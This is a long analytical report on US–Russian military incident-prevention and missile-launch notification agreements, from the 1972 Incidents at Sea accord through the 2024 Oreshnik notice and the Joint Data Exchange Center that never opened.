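The agreement requires ships to stay "well clear" of each other but sets no minimum distance. A fixed number would make violations easier to prove, but a captain could also steer right up to the limit and claim to have obeyed. The looser wording lets experienced sailors judge the distance, allowing for weather and speed, but leaves much room for dispute afterwards about whether a ship complied.

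When an American captain believes that a Russian frigate came too close, the U.S. Navy complains to the Russian navy through the naval attachés, the officers posted to each country's embassy. Delegations from the two navies also meet once a year to review such cases. The subjects at the July 2018 meeting in Moscow included Russian fighters intercepting American aircraft in international airspace, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018). Relations between the two governments had been poor since Russia seized Crimea four years earlier.

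The original talks took just two nine-day sessions. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to the naval staffs, who treated the talks as a practical matter and kept them away from political attention. This approach probably also explains much of the agreement's long life. The agreement requires neither navy to give up a ship or a weapon, both have crews who could die in a collision, and each can retaliate in kind if the other behaves dangerously. According to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*, eleven other NATO members signed similar agreements with Moscow, which suggests that they saw value in the American one.

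It is harder to establish how far the agreement has reduced incidents. John Lehman, secretary of the navy under Reagan, said in 1985 that they were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". His testimony is good evidence because he had access to the navy's reports and little sympathy for the Soviet fleet, but he gave no figures. The rules also do not cover submarines following each other under water, where some of the most dangerous encounters took place. And they cannot stop a government that wants to intimidate. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft, whose pilots almost certainly knew the rules, made low, close passes over the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic Sea.

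In 2012, US and Russian delegations celebrated the fortieth anniversary of the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) at the Naval Observatory in Washington. The agreement was still in force ten years later, but Russia was at war in Ukraine, and the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) told readers not to expect another celebration.

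### The duty to consult, and October 1973

The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in June 1973, is the most ambitious and the vaguest of the four agreements. In Article II, each side promises not to threaten or use force against the other, its allies or other countries if doing so might endanger international peace (Alpha History, *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War (1973)*). Under Article IV, if relations involve a risk of nuclear conflict, the two governments must "immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert the danger (Russia Matters, *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*). The agreement provides no procedure or deadline, and each government decides for itself whether the risk exists.

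War broke out in the Middle East less than four months later. For two weeks the agreement seemed to work, or at least both governments behaved as it required. Henry Kissinger flew to Moscow on 20 October and negotiated a cease-fire with Brezhnev, although he would surely have gone without Article IV. Brezhnev sent his warning on 24 October, and Nixon's advisers then ordered the American alert without consulting Moscow. Nixon's reply the next morning cited Article II as a reason the Soviet Union must not send troops.

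Each government could argue that the other had breached the agreement. Brezhnev had hinted at using force, and Washington had answered a request for joint action with a worldwide alert. Each could also claim to have complied, since they exchanged letters throughout. An agreement that can be read as allowing both the threat and the alert offers little protection. Governments are also least likely to honor a duty to consult when one of them is trying to look dangerous, as Washington was that night.

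### The Dangerous Military Activities Agreement of 1989

The 1972 rules applied only at sea. On land, American and Soviet liaison officers worked in each other's zones of Germany for more than forty years. *The U.S. and Russian Militaries Are Talking Again* (Ryan, 2026) describes them as a direct link between commanders on the two sides of the border. In 1985 a Soviet sentry shot and killed one of the American officers, Lieutenant Colonel Arthur Nicholson. Four years later, the heads of the two militaries signed an agreement that covers land, sea and air. According to *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities*, military officers led the negotiations for the first time.

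The full text appears in the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990). It applies to the two countries' forces when they operate close to each other in peacetime, and it names four dangerous activities:

- entering the other country's territory by mistake or because of circumstances beyond the crew's control;
- using a laser in a way that could injure people or damage equipment;
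- hampering the other side's forces, in a way that could cause harm, inside a "special caution area" that both governments have designated;
- interfering with command and control networks in a way that could cause injury or damage.

The agreement sets out a procedure for stray aircraft and ships. Each side keeps trying to reach the other by radio, on frequencies listed in an annex. The crew either leaves or goes to a place that the other side designates, where it can contact its own embassy and get help with repairs. These steps apply even if the country whose territory was entered does not know why the intruder is there. They would have covered the American U-2 that strayed over Soviet territory in October 1962, but not the Korean airliner of 1983, because the agreement protects only military equipment.

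The rule on command networks has since attracted the most interest. The agreement defines interference as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the systems through which a military controls its people and equipment. A unit that detects such interference "may" tell the other side's forces nearby. If those forces find they are causing it, they must stop it quickly. The 1971 agreement, by contrast, obliges a government to report interference with its warning systems, wherever it comes from, but does not require anyone to end it.

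An article published by Russia Matters suggests using the 1989 rule as a guide for preventing cyber incidents that could lead to war. The principle carries over well, but the wording would need to change. A hacker in Moscow or Maryland is not operating "in proximity" to the other side's forces, so a cyber version would have to drop that condition. It would also have to reconsider the rule's limit to interference that could injure someone or damage equipment, because an intruder who quietly copies data from a command network might do neither and still cause panic when discovered.

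Each military reports incidents through the other country's defense attaché in its own capital. A joint commission is supposed to meet at least once a year to review compliance. Either country can leave the agreement with six months' written notice.

### A collision over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper surveillance drone over the Black Sea. The American military said the fighters dumped fuel on the drone in international airspace and one then struck its propeller, forcing its operators to ditch it. Moscow denied that its aircraft had touched the drone, blamed a sharp maneuver, and said the fighters were responding to a violation of a no-fly zone that Russia had declared near Crimea. Both accounts are in AP's *US and Russia agree to reestablish military dialogue after Ukraine talks* (2026). Video that the Pentagon released shows a jet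 releasing fuel and, later, a damaged propeller, but not the moment of impact.

If the American account is right, the 1971 agreement does not apply, because the incident involved no nuclear weapon or warning system. The duty to consult under the 1973 agreement applies only if someone sees a risk of nuclear conflict, and neither government suggested there was one.

The 1972 agreement looks more promising, since it covers aircraft over the high seas and requires pilots to use the greatest caution. But it defines aircraft as manned military craft, and its ban on dropping hazardous objects protects ships, so under a strict reading it gives drones no protection.

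The definition in the 1989 agreement is wider and includes any military aircraft except spacecraft, but the agreement restricts only certain listed activities, and the incident does not clearly fit any of them. The fighters used no laser, and there is no public sign that the two governments had designated the Black Sea a special caution area. Even a government that accepted Russia's claim to Crimea would not have to treat a closed zone over international waters as Russian territory. The remaining activity is interference with command networks. A drone depends on a radio link to its crew, so an American lawyer could argue that dumping fuel on it endangered the link. The argument would be weak, however, because a broken propeller is a mechanical failure. It seems that aircraft of two nuclear powers can collide without either side clearly breaking a rule meant to prevent such incidents.

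The procedures are more helpful than the prohibitions. Under the 1989 agreement the two militaries must exchange information about incidents, and the yearly naval meeting gives them another chance to discuss them. In practice the two defense ministers spoke by telephone the next day. None of this settled what had happened, because no agreement provides for an investigator whom both sides would accept.

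The gap for drones would be fairly easy to close, and an obvious first step would be to redefine "aircraft". Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, said in August 2017 that the two countries could refresh the 1972 agreement, but Washington might have been missing the signal, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute.

### Lines for Syria and Ukraine, and the contacts of 2026

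From September 2015, US and Russian aircraft were both flying over Syria, often over the same towns. The next month, the two sides agreed on a flight-safety memorandum. According to Russia Matters, it required crews to keep a safe distance and follow set procedures, opened a ground link in case radio contact between aircraft failed, and set up a working group to deal with problems. The Americans also told the Russians where US special forces were so that Russian aircraft would not bomb them. In November 2017, officers reportedly added a dividing line along the Euphrates River, with advance notice of any crossing.

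The line's hardest test came in February 2018, when Syrian government forces and Russian mercenaries attacked a position in eastern Syria where American special forces were stationed. American officers called the Russian command, which said that its own troops were not involved, and American aircraft and artillery then destroyed much of the attacking force. The line did not prevent the battle, but it let both militaries treat the dead as outside Russia's armed forces, which may have mattered more for keeping the peace between them. The memorandum was still in force in January 2020, but it lost most of its purpose when the Syrian government fell in December 2024.

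The Ukraine line began in March 2022, days after the Russian invasion, and connected the American military headquarters in Germany with the Russian Defense Ministry. It was meant to keep an accident near NATO's borders from escalating. American forces were not fighting in Ukraine, so there were no shared flight paths to manage, and the line came with no rules of conduct. Staff tested it daily, but by that November American officers had reportedly used it for a real concern only once. Perhaps few incidents needed it, or both sides preferred to talk at a higher level.

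On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, US European Command announced that the United States and Russia would restore the high-level military dialogue suspended in 2021. They agreed to this at talks in Abu Dhabi on ending the war in Ukraine. The dialogue lets senior officers reach each other quickly and share information about coming military movements, according to The Washington Times (2026). Ryan, a retired American army officer who took part in many earlier exchanges, notes that rare calls had continued since the suspension, so the new dialogue must involve more than calls. In the 2000s, the command's yearly plan listed about 100 events with Russian counterparts. The command did not announce who would lead the new contacts. General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands American and NATO forces in Europe, is the apparent choice, but Ryan thinks Grynkewich's headquarters is not the best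 place to plan talks on strategic nuclear weapons. Ryan expects the dialogue to be less helpful than people hope, but "better than not talking at all".

So far it has not led to nuclear talks. Ryabkov said in October 2026 that there was no bilateral dialogue on arms control, only chance meetings at international events, the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reported. Grynkewich told an Italian newspaper in November that open channels help prevent misunderstandings, according to the Russian state broadcaster Vesti (2026).

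Much of the friction is now between Russia and America's European allies. In September 2025 Russian drones flew into Poland, where NATO aircraft shot some of them down, and NATO jets escorted three Russian warplanes out of Estonian airspace. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported that Jared Kushner, the American envoy, argued in November 2026 that Russia, NATO and Europe would need emergency hotlines after the war. According to Vesti, Alexander Grushko, another Russian deputy foreign minister, had told an interviewer a month earlier that an emergency channel with NATO already existed and that both sides used it when necessary. Even a reliable hotline would leave the crews without common rules, because Poland and Estonia are not among the twelve NATO members that signed incidents-at-sea agreements with Moscow, and the 1989 procedure for aircraft that stray across a border binds only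 Russia and the United States.

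## Advance notice of missile launches and strategic exercises

The United States and Russia regularly fire unarmed long-range missiles to train crews and check that old missiles still work. These tests can cause alarm on the other side of the world because, for the first minute or two, they look much the same on satellite as an attack. Since 1988 the two countries have had to tell each other about these launches at least a day ahead, and since 1990 they have also had to announce one large bomber exercise a year.

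### The 1988 launch agreement

*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper et al., 2026) recounts that President Reagan first proposed a broader arrangement in November 1982, with notice of every test of an ICBM, an SLBM or an intermediate-range land-based missile, whatever its direction. Soviet negotiators would not separate the idea from a treaty on the weapons themselves. By spring 1988 both sides had written similar notice procedures into the draft of START, the treaty to cut long-range weapons, but the rest of the draft was far from finished. In mid-May, Secretary of State George Shultz suggested signing the procedures on their own, according to the US State Department. He and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did so in Moscow on 31 May. START took another three years and expired in 2009, but the notice agreement did not expire with it because it had been signed separately.

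Article I of the 1988 agreement requires each country to notify the other, through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, at least 24 hours before any launch of an ICBM or SLBM, whether or not it is a test. The notice must give the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. By covering all launches, the agreement closed the gap left by the 1971 accidents agreement. It also went further than SALT II, a 1979 treaty that never entered into force, which would have exempted all SLBM launches and single ICBM launches within national territory.

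Under Article II, a notice is valid for four days, counting from the launch date it gives. If bad weather or a faulty part delays the test, the testing side can still launch within those four days without a new notice. It does not have to report a cancellation either, so warning officers may spend four days expecting a cancelled launch.

Article III sets out how precise the notice must be. For a launch from land, the notice must name the launch area. For a launch from a submarine, it need only name a body of water or a quadrant of an ocean (roughly a quarter of it), because a more exact location would help the other navy find the submarine. The notice must also give geographic coordinates for the impact area, either of its boundary points or of the center of a circle with a stated radius. The testing side decides how large the impact area is.

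The remaining articles let the two governments consult and propose amendments, and do not affect their other agreements. The agreement has no end date, and either side can withdraw with 12 months' written notice.

A launch notice does not have to state the hour of launch, the type of missile, or the number of missiles or warheads. START required notices to state the type of missile, and also required notice when ICBMs or SLBMs were used to carry objects into the upper atmosphere or space, but those requirements ended with the treaty. Nobody inspects the missile beforehand, and neither side has to report afterwards on how the test went.

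### A Minuteman test, step by step

On 3 March 2026, less than a month after New START expired, the US Air Force launched an unarmed Minuteman III from Vandenberg in California. The missile carried two re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they re-enter the atmosphere (C4 Defence, 2026). When a reporter asked whether the United States had given notice, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov replied that the 1988 agreement "is working" (B92's *Moscow admits*, 2026).

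The notice is not public. The table applies the agreement's rules to this test, assuming that the notice gave 3 March as the date and that the missile took the usual route to Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands, about 4,200 miles away.

| Time | Event | What Russian warning officers know | What they cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to five days before | Washington publishes hazard warnings for ships and aircraft | Parts of the Pacific will be dangerous on certain dates | Many other explanations, since the warnings do not mention a missile |
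| At least 24 hours before | The American center sends the notice to the Russian Defense Ministry, where staff translate it and pass it on | The date, the launch area and the impact area | More than one missile, or a false notice |
| First two minutes of flight | A satellite detects the exhaust | A rocket has left the announced area on the announced date | A turn toward Russia |
| About three minutes into flight | The motors burn out | The missile is heading southwest across the Pacific | Launches from other places |
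| About half an hour into flight | The re-entry vehicles come down | The flight matched the notice | That the missile carried something other than what Washington later announced |

If a fault had delayed the launch until 5 March, the original notice would still have covered it, but a launch on 7 March would have needed a new one.

In this example, the missile's direction reassures Russian officers more than the notice does. The notice matters more when the direction is ambiguous. A missile fired from a submarine in the North Atlantic might appear for several minutes to be heading for Russia, and officers can compare its track with the coordinates they were given. They can also tell their commanders about the test the day before, when nobody is under pressure to decide anything.

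### Notice of one bomber exercise a year

Bomber exercises can also cause alarm, though more slowly than missile launches, because crews may load weapons, move aircraft to other airfields and take off in large numbers, as they would before a war. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises*, signed in Wyoming on 23 September 1989 and in force since 1 January 1990, addresses this problem. Each calendar year, each side must give at least 14 days' notice, through the centers, of one major exercise of its strategic forces that includes heavy bombers. Like the launch agreement, this one came out of the START negotiations, has no end date and allows withdrawal with 12 months' notice.

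The longer notice makes sense because satellites can detect preparations for such an exercise days before the first aircraft takes off. But under the 1989 agreement, each country has to announce only one large bomber exercise a year, and exercises without heavy bombers are exempt. The agreement would probably not have covered a staff drill like Able Archer 83. An ICBM or SLBM launch during any exercise still requires its own notice under the 1988 agreement. According to Alberque and colleagues, the two governments have regularly used the 1989 agreement, though they give no count of the notices.

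### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, off Norway's northwest coast, to study the northern lights over Svalbard. According to the US European Command, the rocket flew north on a steep path and reached an altitude of 1,453 kilometers.

The scientists had told more than 30 countries about the launch, including Russia. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects Russian and Western accounts of the incident. One Russian newspaper reported that the notice gave the launch site but not the time, which depended on the weather. The notice went to the Russian Foreign Ministry but never reached the radar crews, and none of these accounts identifies which office failed to pass it on. The Russian military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* wrote in 2014 only that Norway had given its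 warning on time and "something didn't work". The 1988 agreement did not apply, because Norway is not a party to it and the rocket was neither an ICBM nor an SLBM.

Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in northwestern Russia saw what looked like a four-stage missile rising off the Norwegian coast. Its altitude and distance seemed to match those of the Trident II, an American submarine missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). *Krasnaya Zvezda* treats the incident as part of the history of a different station, at Pechora, though both stations may have tracked the rocket.

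Although Petrov had dismissed five apparent missiles in 1983, a single one still caused worry because the Russian military had studied a plan of attack that began with one missile. Its warhead would explode high above the ground and blind the Russian radars before the main strike.

Accounts disagree about how far the alarm went. The next day President Yeltsin told reporters that he had used his "black suitcase", which connects a Russian president to his nuclear commanders, for the first time, and that he and his generals had followed the rocket from beginning to end. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the computers had classified the rocket as a combat missile and automatically activated the briefcase, but that the alert reportedly never reached the crews at missile bases. According to the Nuclear Museum, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress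 in 1996 that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert". Some American writers describe a much greater danger. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, and Joseph Cirincione wrote in 2013 that Yeltsin's senior officers were believed to have told him he had to launch.

Pavel Podvig, a leading specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks the danger has been badly exaggerated. He told Russia Matters that the alarm probably got no higher than the command center of the early-warning force. He said the Russian system is not designed to launch anything in response to a single missile, and its standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. They had a motive, since the war in Chechnya was going badly and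 the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested within two days that the Kremlin was using the rocket to remind the West of its nuclear weapons. The warning officers also had a motive, because they were resisting a plan to put them under the missile forces and the incident let them show Yeltsin how useful they were.

Podvig's version seems closer to the truth. Yeltsin is the only witness who claimed to have used the briefcase, and he had good reason to embellish. Podvig relies on the system's design and on conversations with people who knew it, which are better evidence of how the system was supposed to work than of what happened. But no named witness supports the story that generals urged a launch. Most accounts agree that officers realized within minutes that the rocket was no threat. The loss of the notice is also well established. The incident helped persuade both governments to agree in 2000 on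 plans for wider notices, covering space launches and more types of missile.

### The record since 2023

When President Putin suspended New START in February 2023, the Russian Foreign Ministry said Russia would keep giving notice of missile tests. In late March, Ryabkov seemed to reverse this, telling reporters that there would be "no notifications at all" (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia Stops Sharing Missile Test Info with US, Opens Drills*). He then spoke of activities "under the treaty", so he may have meant only New START. By 30 March, Russia's position was that it would keep sending notices under the 1988 agreement, though Ryabkov would not say whether they would cover every test that New START had covered (ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal*, 2023). In June, he told TASS that both sides would keep to the 1988 procedures. In December, Sergei Karakayev,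 the commander of Russia's missile forces, said each country was still announcing its launches at least 24 hours ahead (TASS's *Russia, US notify each other on every ICBM launch*).

Most of this is one government's description of its own conduct. Ryabkov's answer about the Minuteman test is better evidence, because he was speaking for the side that received the notice. The public record of notice for Russia's May 2026 test of its new Sarmat ICBM consists of the Kremlin's own statement, reported by Space War, that it had told Washington. In August, the United States and 40 other countries called on governments to give a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches. The Russian Foreign Ministry called the appeal muddled and said it was not aimed at Russia, which already exchanges such notices with the United States (RT, 2026). Russia also has a notification agreement with China.

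Alberque and colleagues find no reported disruption of the 1988 agreement since it entered into force, and treat the absence of accusations as a sign that both sides still comply. This inference is reasonable because an ICBM launch is hard to hide from the other side's satellites. If Russia had launched one without notice, Washington would almost certainly have known and would have had little reason to keep quiet. The same inference would be weak for the accidents agreement, because a government can hide a damaged warhead.

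### The Oreshnik notice

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at an aerospace plant in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile can carry nuclear warheads but carried none in this attack. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Russia's center sent the American center an automatic warning 30 minutes before the launch, according to TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*. The Pentagon confirmed on the day of the strike that Moscow had used the risk reduction link to notify Washington "briefly before the launch". Its spokeswoman would not say whether "briefly" meant days, hours or minutes, so the 30-minute figure comes only from Moscow.

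Washington may have known earlier. The American embassy in Kyiv warned of a possible major air attack before the strike, according to Meduza's *Russia hits gas field near Lviv in Oreshnik ballistic missile strike* (2026). American intelligence might have spotted the preparations, or Moscow might have sent an earlier message that neither side has disclosed.

Russian officials contradicted each other about whether Russia had to give notice of the Oreshnik launch. Peskov said it did not, because the Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile, and in TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says* he presented the warning as a voluntary act of responsibility. A few days later, Ryabkov said Russia had given the warning under the existing agreement on launch notices, which he dated to 1989 (TASS's *Russia expects US to continue warning about ballistic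 missile launches as well*). Podvig also thinks Moscow sends Oreshnik notices to comply with the 1988 agreement.

The answer depends on whether the Oreshnik is an ICBM. The 1988 text does not define the term, but arms control treaties put the lower limit at a range of 5,500 kilometers. The Pentagon called the Oreshnik an intermediate-range missile based on the design of Russia's RS-26 ICBM. *Russia’s Oreshnik Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile Used In Large-Scale Attack On Ukraine* (Newdick, 2026) gives an estimated maximum range of 3,400 miles (about 5,470 kilometers), just under the limit. Open Nuclear Network's *The Return of the IRBM* gives a range of 5,800 kilometers or more with some payloads, which is above the limit.

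Peskov's reading is stronger because both governments classify the missile as intermediate-range. If Ryabkov was right, Russia had to give the United States 24 hours' notice, and 30 minutes' warning would have violated the agreement he was praising. Even if the notice was voluntary, it was useful, because American satellites would detect a large rocket, derived from an ICBM, taking off in the middle of a war, and officers would have a few minutes to work out where it was going. Half an hour is enough time to warn the officers, provided the American center passes the message on at once.

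Russia fired a second Oreshnik at western Ukraine in January 2026. The embassy again warned of a major attack beforehand, but analysts disagreed about whether Moscow had sent a notice, and FDD's Long War Journal (2026) called the matter unclear.

### What the notices do not cover

Missiles with ranges below 5,500 kilometers are the most obvious gap in the notification requirements. The gap made sense in 1988 because Washington and Moscow had just signed a treaty to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. That treaty has collapsed, and Russia has ended its moratorium on deploying such missiles, as the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports.

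Lowering the limit to 500 kilometers would be difficult in practice because no army will announce combat strikes a day ahead. Russia, for example, fired 13 other ballistic missiles at Ukraine on the night of the second Oreshnik strike, according to Newdick. The United States would not want to announce its own strikes either. A rule for tests alone would be easier to accept, and India and Pakistan already have one for their surface-to-surface ballistic missiles. The United States and Russia could also treat the Oreshnik notice as a precedent and require notice of both test and combat launches of any missile derived from an ICBM, with a shorter deadline for combat launches.

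Cruise missiles are harder to include. They fly low and under power for most of their flight, and warning systems designed for ballistic missiles may not detect them, so a test is unlikely to set off the kind of alarm that the 1988 agreement was meant to prevent. But some cruise missiles carry nuclear warheads, and one that strayed across a border might cause panic because nobody had detected it approaching. The United States resisted including cruise missiles in the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement under which many countries announce their launches. Alberque and colleagues recommend adding them. A rule limited to tests of nuclear-capable models would spare both militaries from reporting every conventional cruise missile they fire.

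A government could also use a test notice to hide a real attack, but not a large first strike. Destroying the other side's silos and bases would take hundreds of warheads, and notice of one test in the Pacific would not account for the other launches. The notice would also draw attention to the launch site a day early.

That reply is less convincing for the attack Russian officers feared in 1995, in which one warhead would blind the radars before the main strike. A notice of a submarine launch may give the launch area only as a quarter of an ocean, and the testing side can make the impact area as large as it likes, so in the first minutes the other side might have little to check the missile's track against. Under Article IV the two governments could agree to state the number and type of missiles, limit the size of the impact area and shorten the four-day period. Their navies would probably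 accept stating the number and type more readily than disclosing where a submarine will be.

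## Why the joint early-warning center was never opened

Launch notices cannot correct a false alarm when nothing has been launched, but a second warning system could. For the United States and Russia, the obvious second system was the other country's. In a joint statement in September 1998, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to continuously exchange data on the missile and space launches that each side's system detected, and raised the possibility of a center where American and Russian officers would work together. The two militaries ran a temporary center over the new year of 1999-2000, but the permanent one, planned for Moscow, never opened.

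### The new year watch in Colorado

The temporary center was a response to the Y2K bug, a fault in older computers that stored years as two digits and might confuse 2000 with 1900. Experts worried that a faulty satellite component, radar or data link might report a launch that had not happened, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000). They did not expect the bug to launch a missile.

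Russia pulled out of the project when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999, and returned only after much American persuasion. The two defense ministers signed an agreement on the center that September. The Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* reports that by then Moscow had backed away from an earlier proposal to host American officers in Russia as well.

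Nineteen Russian officers came to Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs for a joint watch that began on 30 December and was planned to last until 15 January. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators. NORAD supplied the data from its nearby command post. If a launch appeared, the crew would discuss it and report to Moscow on a dedicated secure telephone line. The two sides had agreed to share only seven facts: the time and place of launch, the direction, the time and place of impact, the type of booster, and whether there was one missile or several.

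Russia would not contribute electronic data from its own warning system, although its officers could pass on information by telephone. Some analysts suspected that Moscow did not want the Americans to learn how far the system had decayed since the Soviet collapse.

The crews saw no unexpected launches. They did see Russian troops fire three Scud missiles into Chechnya, but the missiles' range was below the 500-kilometer minimum for joint monitoring. The watch showed that the two militaries could staff a warning center together, but it did not test whether Moscow would share its own data or trust American data during an alarm.

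### The June 2000 agreement

Clinton and the new Russian president, Vladimir Putin, signed the agreement on a permanent Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow on 4 June 2000. The full text is in the White House's *The President's Trip to Europe* (2000). Each side would report, as close to real time as possible, the launches its satellites and radars detected. The exchange would grow in three phases.

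| Phase | Launches to report | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| I | ICBMs, SLBMs and, with rare exceptions, space rockets belonging to either country | None |
| II | Also other ballistic missiles belonging to either country | Range over 1,500 km or peak altitude over 500 km |
| III | Also other countries' ballistic missiles on a path over or into American or Russian territory | Range over 500 km or peak altitude over 500 km |
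| III | Also other countries' space rockets whose initial direction would take them over either country within half an orbit | None |
| III | Also any other foreign launch that might confuse the other side's warning system | The reporting side's judgment |

The altitude thresholds matter because a rocket fired steeply can climb very high and still land close by, as research rockets often do. The agreement counted a research rocket as a ballistic missile even though it carries no weapon. A repeat of the 1995 Norwegian launch would therefore have come under Phase II if the rocket counted as American, or Phase III if it did not. A joint commission had to approve each move to the next phase, so either government could have kept the center at Phase I indefinitely.

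A report on a missile launch would have contained much the same seven facts as the reports in Colorado. For a space rocket, the agreement required only the time, type, area and direction of launch. Neither side had to say which satellite or radar a report came from, and neither could pass the other's information to a third country without written permission.

The two governments intended to open the center within a year and share its costs equally. Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Russian Missile Center Faces Another Hurdle* describes the planned site as a renovated kindergarten. The staff would have included 16 Americans and 81 Russians, with 62 of the Russians working as guards, cooks, cleaners and electricians. Two duty officers from each country would have worked each shift. But Article 15 prohibited construction until separate agreements on liability for damage were in force, and the two governments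 had not yet negotiated them.

### The December 2000 memorandum

The June agreement covered launches that sensors had already detected. On 16 December the two foreign ministers, Madeleine Albright and Igor Ivanov, signed a companion memorandum under which each side would also announce launches in advance and confirm them afterwards. The table compares the memorandum with the 1988 launch agreement, based on Bleek's *U.S., Russia Sign Missile- and Space-Launch Notification Deal* (2001) and Alberque and colleagues.

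| | 1988 agreement | December 2000 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | All ICBM and SLBM launches | Ballistic missiles with a range or peak altitude over 500 km; combat launches can be exempt |
| Space rockets | Not covered | Covered, with exceptions for reasons such as national security |
| Advance notice | At least 24 hours | Between 24 hours and 30 days before the launch window opens |
| Launch window | Four days | Four days; an hour's notice extends it |
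| Notice after launch | None | Within 48 hours |
| Other events | None | Voluntary notice of satellites forced out of orbit and of experiments that might disturb warning radars |

Alberque and colleagues write that a missile had to exceed 500 kilometers in both range and altitude, while Bleek writes that either was enough. Bleek's version is probably right, because it came from an American official involved in the talks and matches the wording of the June agreement.

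The memorandum's biggest addition was coverage of shorter-range missiles and space rockets. But it exempted combat launches, so it would not necessarily have required notice of the Oreshnik strike in 2024. The two governments also planned to let other countries join, and the Russian Foreign Ministry said the system could serve 200 users, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-Russia MOU on Missile Launches* (2000). All of this was to run through the center in Moscow.

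### What shared data could settle

Suppose the center had reached Phase III, and a third country launched a research rocket from a ship in the North Atlantic. It climbs to 900 kilometers and falls into the ocean 1,000 kilometers to the west, far from both Russia and the United States. An American satellite detects the exhaust within a minute. A Russian satellite with a poor view of the area detects it after two and a half minutes, just before the motors burn out. Russian officers know that something has taken off from waters where American submarines may be on patrol, but they have too few observations to tell its direction. Their radars might need several more minutes to find it, which is a large part of the flight time of a submarine-launched ballistic missile.

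At about three minutes, the center receives an American report that gives the launch position to within about a mile and the direction to the nearest degree. Rounding the direction could shift the rocket's path by up to nine kilometers over this flight, too little to matter in judging whether the rocket is heading toward Russia. If the officers believe the report, they know there is one rocket and it is flying away from them. They still do not know for certain who launched it or what it carries.

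The agreement might not have required Washington to send this report. Because the rocket was heading toward neither country, the duty would have applied only if American officers thought the launch might confuse the Russian system. To judge that, they would have needed to know that the Russian satellite had a poor view of the area, a weakness Moscow would want to hide. Russian officers at the center could have asked about the launch, but the two governments had not yet agreed on a procedure for ambiguous cases.

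Moscow might not believe an American report that a launch was a harmless research rocket, because an American government planning an attack would say the same thing. The Russian officers would receive only a processed result from an unnamed source, so they could not check how the Americans had reached it. Months of routine reports would give them some basis for trust, because they could compare American data with launches that their own system had detected clearly. Even so, an adversary could report accurately for years and then send a false report to hide an attack.

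However, a false American report would not deceive Russia for long, because Russian radars would start to detect a large first strike within minutes. Russian officers could therefore treat the report as a reason to wait for the radars without trusting it completely. That might persuade an officer who already doubts the alarm, as Petrov did in 1983, but probably not a commander who expects an attack and believes he will lose his missiles if he waits.

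A false alarm would have been harder to resolve if no rocket had been launched. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) argues that the most important function of American warning satellites so far has been to assure leaders that nobody has launched. But the reports planned for the center described only launches that a side had detected. If Russian screens had shown five missiles, as in 1983, the American computers would have sent nothing. That could have meant that there were no missiles, that the link had failed or that Washington was hiding an attack. A Russian officer would have had to ask the American at the next desk, whose superiors might know no more than he did. A regular report that each system was working and had detected no launches would have helped, although that report could also have been false.

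### Why the plan stalled

The official obstacle was a dispute over liability and tax. The United States wanted its government, staff and contractors in Russia protected from lawsuits and taxes. The most detailed record is a leaked American cable, the State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008). When a Russian lawyer asked what damage the Americans had in mind, their examples included a drunken visitor destroying computers and an accident in the parking lot. After some resistance, the Russian delegation provisionally agreed that the governments would not sue each other, and accepted qualified protection for American officials. It refused to protect contractors, because it thought they should buy insurance and obey Russian law. Its leader said that the Foreign Ministry could not defend immunity for private firms before the Russian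 parliament.

Although the dispute was a real obstacle, the two governments settled similar ones in 2006. In June, Moscow extended an agreement covering American programs to secure and dismantle Soviet-era weapons, accepting liability and tax terms that it had long criticized, according to Arms Control Today. Russia had more to gain from that agreement than from the center, since Washington was paying for much of the work. That autumn the two sides also settled liability for a plutonium disposal project, and American negotiators then used that settlement as their model for the center. The two governments argued for eight years over a small office, which suggests that neither was in much of a hurry to open it.

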